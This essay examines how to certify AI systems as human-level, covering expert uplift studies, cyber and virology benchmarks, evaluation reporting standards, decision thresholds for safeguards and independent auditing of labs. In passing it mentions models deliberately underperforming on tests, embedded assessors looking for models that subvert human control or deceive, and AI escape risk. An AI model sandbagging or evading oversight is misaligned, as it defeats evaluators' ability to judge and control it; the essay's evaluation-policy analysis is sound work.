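Experts may gain more from a model than novices do, because they know what to ask and can spot bad advice. In a 2024 OpenAI study with 50 experts and 50 students, access to GPT-4 raised experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a clearer gain for biologists with PhDs, who scored 0.64 on a planning exercise with the model and 0.37 with the internet alone, though even the best plan was not fully workable. Both studies tested plans on paper.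 There seem to be no laboratory trials with experts, although OpenAI's Critical threshold is about experts.

OpenAI has no human scores to compare with for that threshold either. It asks models to predict the results of unpublished experiments, and for three of its four current tests it set the pass mark partly by surveying 14 outside experts. Astra fell short on all four. OpenAI calls the pass marks preliminary and says they were difficult to set. They are based on experts' opinions about what a dangerous model would score rather than on measurements, although this is a reasonable substitute when nobody can do the task unaided.

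### Cyber tasks graded by years of experience

UK AISI grades its cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks, which require less than a year's experience. By late 2025 the best models completed half. In 2025 the institute tested the first model to complete an expert-level task, which typically requires more than ten years' experience.

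The grades are easy to understand but also easy to read too much into, because they describe the tasks, and the institute reports no scores for people at each level. Someone with ten years' experience might fail many expert-level tasks outside their speciality, so a model that completes one has not matched such a person. A professional also has to combine many skills in a single operation. In the institute's simulated computer network, which requires long sequences of steps, models in 2025 increasingly reached the easiest of the first three targets but rarely the other two.

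Tasks that are hard for people are not always hard for models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from an outside test that uses real software with no planted flaws.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 | 63 |
| Medium | 15 | 30 |
| Hard | 17 | 39 |
| Elite | 0 | 0 |

Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, and apart from the Elite challenges, Sol did worst on the Easy ones. Chance may explain some of this. But if the difficulty labels don't predict which challenges a model will solve, we can infer little about what it will do next from a statement such as "the model has reached medium level". The zeros in the last row are more informative, since they indicate a kind of work that neither model could do.

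The software around a model also affects its score. UK AISI spent two weeks improving one agent's tools and instructions without changing the model, and the agent's success rate rose by almost ten percentage points. An attacker might find improvements that the testers missed, so a low score is again weaker evidence than a high one.

OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, Critical, is defined by what a model can do, not by comparison with people. One way for a model to reach it is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them without human help. This avoids the argument about which experts to compare with, but the developer must still judge what counts as "many" and "hardened". Before Astra's release, OpenAI announced only that it could not rule out Critical capabilities, which was enough to bring in stronger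 protections. OpenAI later concluded in the system card that Astra had reached the threshold.

In cyber tests, too, a model can succeed by remembering published material. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then remembered a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built another version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended.

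### What developers report about their tests

Readers can judge an expert baseline only if the developer describes it. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* calls for developers to report how they recruited participants, how they got them to perform at their best and how well the participants did. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. Every report should also state what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, an independent body can see it and vouch for it. *STREAM* covers how well a report describes a test, so a developer could meet every requirement with a poor test if the report described the test's faults clearly.

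Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports published in spring 2025, before the standard existed. They chose the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed available. For most tests, two of the three researchers assessed the report separately, and then all three settled any disagreements. They also invited the companies to object.

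| Report | Requirements met at least in part, for its best-described test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

The totals differ because some requirements don't apply to every test. For 16 of the 23 requirements, at least one company complied in part or in full, so each company could have improved its report by copying the others. For the VCT, Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. None of the three published an example question, fully described how it had prompted the model, or said what evidence would have led to a different conclusion.

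Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was good. Reed and colleagues added expert scores and found that the model was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and about level with them on the others. However, they note that on the VCT the experts had to find every true statement, while the model had only to choose a single correct answer, which is easier.

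The same change of format also obscured an improvement in OpenAI's models. OpenAI's report used the single-answer version, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio used the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Anyone who relied on OpenAI's report would have concluded that the models' virology skills had stopped improving, at a time when o3 was overtaking nearly all of the experts.

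OpenAI's 2026 card for Astra is better in several of these respects. It states a threshold for every biology test, uses the harder version of the VCT and explains how OpenAI counted refusals. For ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, it gives the number of scientists and their qualifications, but not their average score, time limit, pay or permitted tools. Liu and colleagues published such details for ABC-Bench, so readers can work out that its median expert may have scored zero on one task. The Astra card doesn't give readers enough information to make a similar check on the 54% that Astra failed to reach.

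## What should be shown before a system is declared human-level

The case for calling a system human-level has five premises. If they all hold, the system performs at human level on the work named in the claim, compared with the people named in it. If one is missing, the evidence usually still supports a more limited claim.

| Premise | Minimum evidence | What the verdict shrinks to without it |
|---|---|---|
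| The score matches the human baseline within a margin | A margin fixed beforehand, and an interval inside it that allows for chance in the cases, the people and the machine's runs | "One study found no clear difference" |
| The baseline represents the people who matter | A named reference group, with its size, recruitment, pay, time and tools | "Level with these particular people, working in this way" |
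| The reference answers are sound | An independent check of a random sample, including items the machine got right | "Agrees with this answer key as often as people do" |
| The tasks represent the work | A comparison of the test items with everything the job involves | "Level on this test" |
| The result holds under the conditions of use | Human and machine scores under each condition that users are certain to meet | "Level under test conditions" |

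A single employer can satisfy the last two premises fairly cheaply. The firm draws a random sample of last month's work, has its staff and the system each do it in the normal way, and asks people who don't know which is which to mark the results. This tests the system on the firm's actual work under its usual conditions, but the result is weak evidence about any other firm. Burnell and colleagues also consider it critical to test a system on the workflows it will be used for, even if it has done well on tests of general ability. They want an independent third party to audit the tasks and the results.

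The third premise needs extra evidence if a program does the marking. *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, recommends checking automatic graders against human judgements on a representative sample of answers. It also warns that automation leads evaluators to favour whatever a program can easily score, which can weaken the fourth premise.

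Moderate doubts about each premise add up. Suppose a certifier is 90% sure of each one and the doubts are independent. The chance that all five hold, and so that the argument works, is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The chance that the system is human-level may be higher, because it could be human-level even if a premise fails. Whether this confidence is enough depends on how people plan to use the verdict.

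### How sure one has to be

Suppose a declaration that a model has reached expert level triggers safeguards. Let *p* be the probability that it has really reached that level, *F* the cost of a false alarm (safeguards on a model that didn't need them) and *M* the cost of a miss (no safeguards on a model that did). The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*)*F*, and the expected cost of not acting is *pM*. Acting is cheaper when

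$$pM > (1-p)F, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), so the developer should act whenever the probability exceeds 10% rather than wait for proof.

*M* should include only the harm that the safeguards would prevent. If they would prevent a third of the total harm, the ratio falls from nine to three and the threshold rises to 25%. A developer may also have an option with a lower expected loss than either full safeguards or none, such as a limited release while testing continues.

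For an employer who wants to replace workers, a false declaration is usually worse than a miss. A false declaration means dismissing experienced people in favour of a worse machine, while a miss means paying them for a few more months. If the false declaration is nine times as bad, the employer should wait until the probability that the system is human-level exceeds 90%. Evidence that justifies safeguards could therefore be far too weak to justify replacing workers. In the terms used by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, safeguards need high recall (catching every capable model), while replacement needs high precision (being right about the models declared capable).

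A test result is not itself a probability of this kind, and neither is a *p*-value. Suppose that before testing there is a 5% chance that a model is at expert level, and that the test flags 80% of models that are and 20% of models that aren't. A flag raises the probability to

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.2} \approx 17\%$$

This mediocre test is good enough to trigger safeguards under the 10% rule, but not for the employer, because even someone who started out 50% confident would end up only 80% confident.

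The people who make the decision often don't bear all the losses from a mistake. Suppose a false claim that a product is human-level would cost its seller £10,000 in refunds and its customers another £80,000, while a missed sale would cost the seller £30,000. The seller's own threshold is 10/(10 + 30), or 25%. If everyone's losses are counted, the threshold should be 90/(90 + 30), or 75%. With dangerous capabilities, the developer's threshold is likely to be too high instead of too low. If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, but the developer would bear only a ninth of the harm from a miss, its private threshold is 50% instead of 10%. These are good reasons to have someone other than the developer set the threshold.

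The required level of confidence needs to be explicit, as a disagreement between METR and Anthropic shows. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. If a rule requires action above a 10% probability, anyone who takes "plausible" to mean more than 10% should have acted, but if the developer must be convinced, METR's finding would not require action.

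Someone has to estimate *F* and *M*, and estimates of the harm from a biological attack are very rough. But the rule depends only on the ratio of the two, so a rough estimate can be enough. If *M* is between nine and 99 times *F*, the threshold is between 1% and 10%, and a 17% probability justifies action anywhere in that range.

### Two sample certificates

A certificate for the 2016 speech result might read as follows.

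| Entry | Switchboard, 2016 |
|---|---|
| System | Microsoft's combination of neural networks, in the revised 2016 version |
| Tasks | 20 recorded calls between strangers on set topics, heard as separate clips |
| People | One vendor's transcribers in routine production, with a second person correcting |
| Scoring | Word error rate against the NIST reference transcripts |
| Result | Machine 5.8%, people 5.9% |
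| Margin | Passes at one point if speakers count as independent, inconclusive at half a point; nobody set a margin beforehand |
| Verdict | At most about a point worse than this vendor's routine service on these calls |
| Gaps | New voices, accents, noise and live use; careful transcribers did better |
| Status | Lapsed by August 2017, when Microsoft announced a new system |

The first premise holds only with a generous margin chosen afterwards, and the second holds only for a company that was already using this vendor. A firm that handles similar calls, and where errors do little harm, could still have used the certificate to plan its own trial.

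The second certificate covers GPT-6 Astra's result on the Virology Capabilities Test.

| Entry | Virology test, 2026 |
|---|---|
| System | GPT-6 Astra, as OpenAI tested it |
| Tasks | Written questions about laboratory experiments, many with an image |
| People | 36 virologists, answering questions in their own fields |
| Scoring | Credit only for finding every true statement and no false one |
| Result | Model 55.8%, or 63.1% if refusals count as correct; virologists' average 22.1%; their 80th percentile 31% |
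| Margin | None needed, since the model leads the average by more than 30 points |
| Verdict | Answers these questions better than the average virologist tested, and better than the 80th percentile |
| Gaps | Laboratory work, help to novices, and whether the key is right where experts dispute it |
| Status | Does not cover GPT-6.2 Astra or a version with different tools |

Here the first premise is secure, but the fourth is weak because advising on a failed experiment is only part of a virologist's work. That matters less when deciding whether to add safeguards. The certificate doesn't then have to show that the model could replace a virologist, because a model that troubleshoots this well has a substantial chance of giving a beginner real help. A laboratory that wanted to rely on the model's advice would first have to check how often its confident answers are wrong.

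OpenAI set the standard at the experts' 80th percentile rather than their average. That seems the wrong choice for a test meant to trigger safeguards, because a harder standard means fewer false alarms but more misses. The choice made no difference on this test.

### When a certificate should end

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. They warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust the model or the software around it and users start using it differently. They recommend periodic deep assessments, extra reviews after events such as a new release or a serious incident, and automatic monitoring of whatever changes quickly.

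A new model version should always end a certificate of human-level performance. To renew the certificate, the developer can run the test on the new version and reuse the earlier human scores, provided the tasks and the tools people normally use have not changed.

Giving a model a new tool, such as a search engine or a laboratory robot, can overturn a finding that it is below expert level, but usually does not overturn a finding that it is above expert level. A developer who relies on a low score to avoid safeguards should therefore retest the model each time it gains a tool. For a product that replaces workers, retesting is wise whether the earlier finding was above or below expert level, because new tools can bring new kinds of error.

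If the questions and answers leak, a result from before the leak remains valid, since the system could not have trained on them. The certifier can no longer use the test to certify systems trained after the leak, although a low score from one of them would still be evidence that it falls short of human level, unless it underperformed deliberately. If nobody knows when the leak happened, the certifier has to replace the questions.

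When a certificate lapses, the response should depend on the consequences of a mistake, as the original decision did. Safeguards should stay in place until new evidence shows that the model doesn't need them. If a machine has replaced transcribers, a person should go back to checking its work.

### Who might issue one

A developer knows its system best and has the most to gain from a particular verdict. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that outside evaluators need expertise and independence, among other things, and should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Brundage and colleagues would also require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. They want contracts with standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and a public-interest body to audit the auditors.

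Since October 2026 some outside evaluators have worked inside the laboratories. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

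OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves its staff and decides on each request for more access.

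Critics doubt this is enough. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that none of them can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

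None of these teams has the job of certifying human-level performance, which in some ways requires less access than they already have. A certifier has to see the exact system, the questions, every answer and the human data, none of which requires reading staff messages. It also needs inside help to find out whether the training data included the test and whether the model performed below its ability.

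Restrictions on publishing are a bigger obstacle. The agreement with Transluce covers at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but Transluce is not allowed to publish results about such models. The public might therefore not learn that a system had passed an expert threshold until after its release. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers must therefore take those conclusions on trust, although METR lists the important kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Transluce likewise plans to report which requests for access OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions. Every certificate should disclose such limits on evidence.

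The certificate should also state how far the certifier relied on the developer's word. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors depend heavily on information from the company, and at the highest, they can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. As of January 2026, they considered the top two levels not yet feasible.

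Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. This is a serious objection to certifying safety. It is a weaker objection to certifying that an AI transcriber makes no more errors than people, because medical researchers worked out how to make such comparisons decades ago. It is somewhat stronger for open-ended professional work, where competent judges disagree about what is good. The guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science doesn't cover expert assessment, uplift studies or the interpretation of results, so it offers certifiers little help with the hardest parts of the job.

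A certifier can report the evidence and the probability that a system performs at human level, and leave a regulator or employer to decide how much certainty is enough.

### Objections to a human standard

Human performance is a useful yardstick because many jobs have no written requirement beyond what competent staff achieve. Romero and colleagues criticise existing "human-level" claims but still use people as the reference for their own scale. Some critics think a fixed requirement would be a better yardstick, and they are right wherever someone can say what the work requires. A reader with such a requirement can use the absolute scores on the certificate and ignore the human comparison.

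Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should measure people working with AI, because contests between machines and people steer developers towards replacing workers and away from abilities such as asking good questions and admitting uncertainty. They cite a study in which improving an AI's standalone accuracy could make the human-AI team less effective, because people found it harder to predict when the AI would be wrong. In another study they cite, non-experts produced better work when a language model commented on their drafts, but experts did worse when the model wrote the draft for them.

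These findings are a good reason not to use a human-level certificate to predict how a team will perform. The argument that benchmarks steer research is less certain, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves note that economic models seldom examine this effect. They would keep tests of AI alone, which they say answer a different question, and they propose three stages: cheap tests of the AI by itself, then tests with simulated users, then trials with real people before deployment. An employer who plans to keep the staff and give them an AI assistant should go straight to trials with real people and doesn't need a human-level certificate.

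The conditions for certification should be fixed before the test. Developers may object that strict conditions amount to raising the standard whenever a machine meets it, so that the machine never gets credit, and this does happen. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers whether they registered in advance what would falsify their conclusions. If a stricter test is introduced later, it should lead to a new certificate, and the old one should remain valid within its scope. For example, IBM's measurement of careful transcribers did not invalidate Microsoft's figure for its own vendor.

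Certifiers can also check whether their conditions are too strict by testing a competent person as though that person were a machine. The person answers the same questions, and the certifier compares the score with everyone else's. In a study with 80% power, someone exactly as good as the other people tested should pass about four times in five. If most professionals would fail, the standard is above human level and should be called something else. Most professionals would probably fail a standard that required a score above the median on all ten mental faculties.

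Human baselines are expensive, but each one can be used to assess many models. This weakens the last objection, that baselines are too slow and expensive when new models appear every few weeks. In the ABC-Bench study, biologists made 34 attempts and received $200 for each completed task, so their fees came to at most $6,800. The researchers compared eight models with the same scores, which brings the fees to at most $850 per model. Recruitment and staff time cost extra, and larger studies cost much more. Kulveit and colleagues suggest shared platforms for recruiting participants, and AI models that imitate people for quick preliminary tests. They accept that such models probably understate people's fatigue, biases and variety, which makes them unsuitable for setting a human baseline.

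Time matters more when the decision is about safeguards than when it is about replacing staff. If a developer plans to add safeguards once there is a 10% probability that a system is human-level, it shouldn't wait for a perfect baseline when early results already put the probability above that. An employer can usually wait, because six weeks spent collecting a baseline costs six weeks of savings, much less than the cost of dismissing a department and then finding that the system does the work worse.
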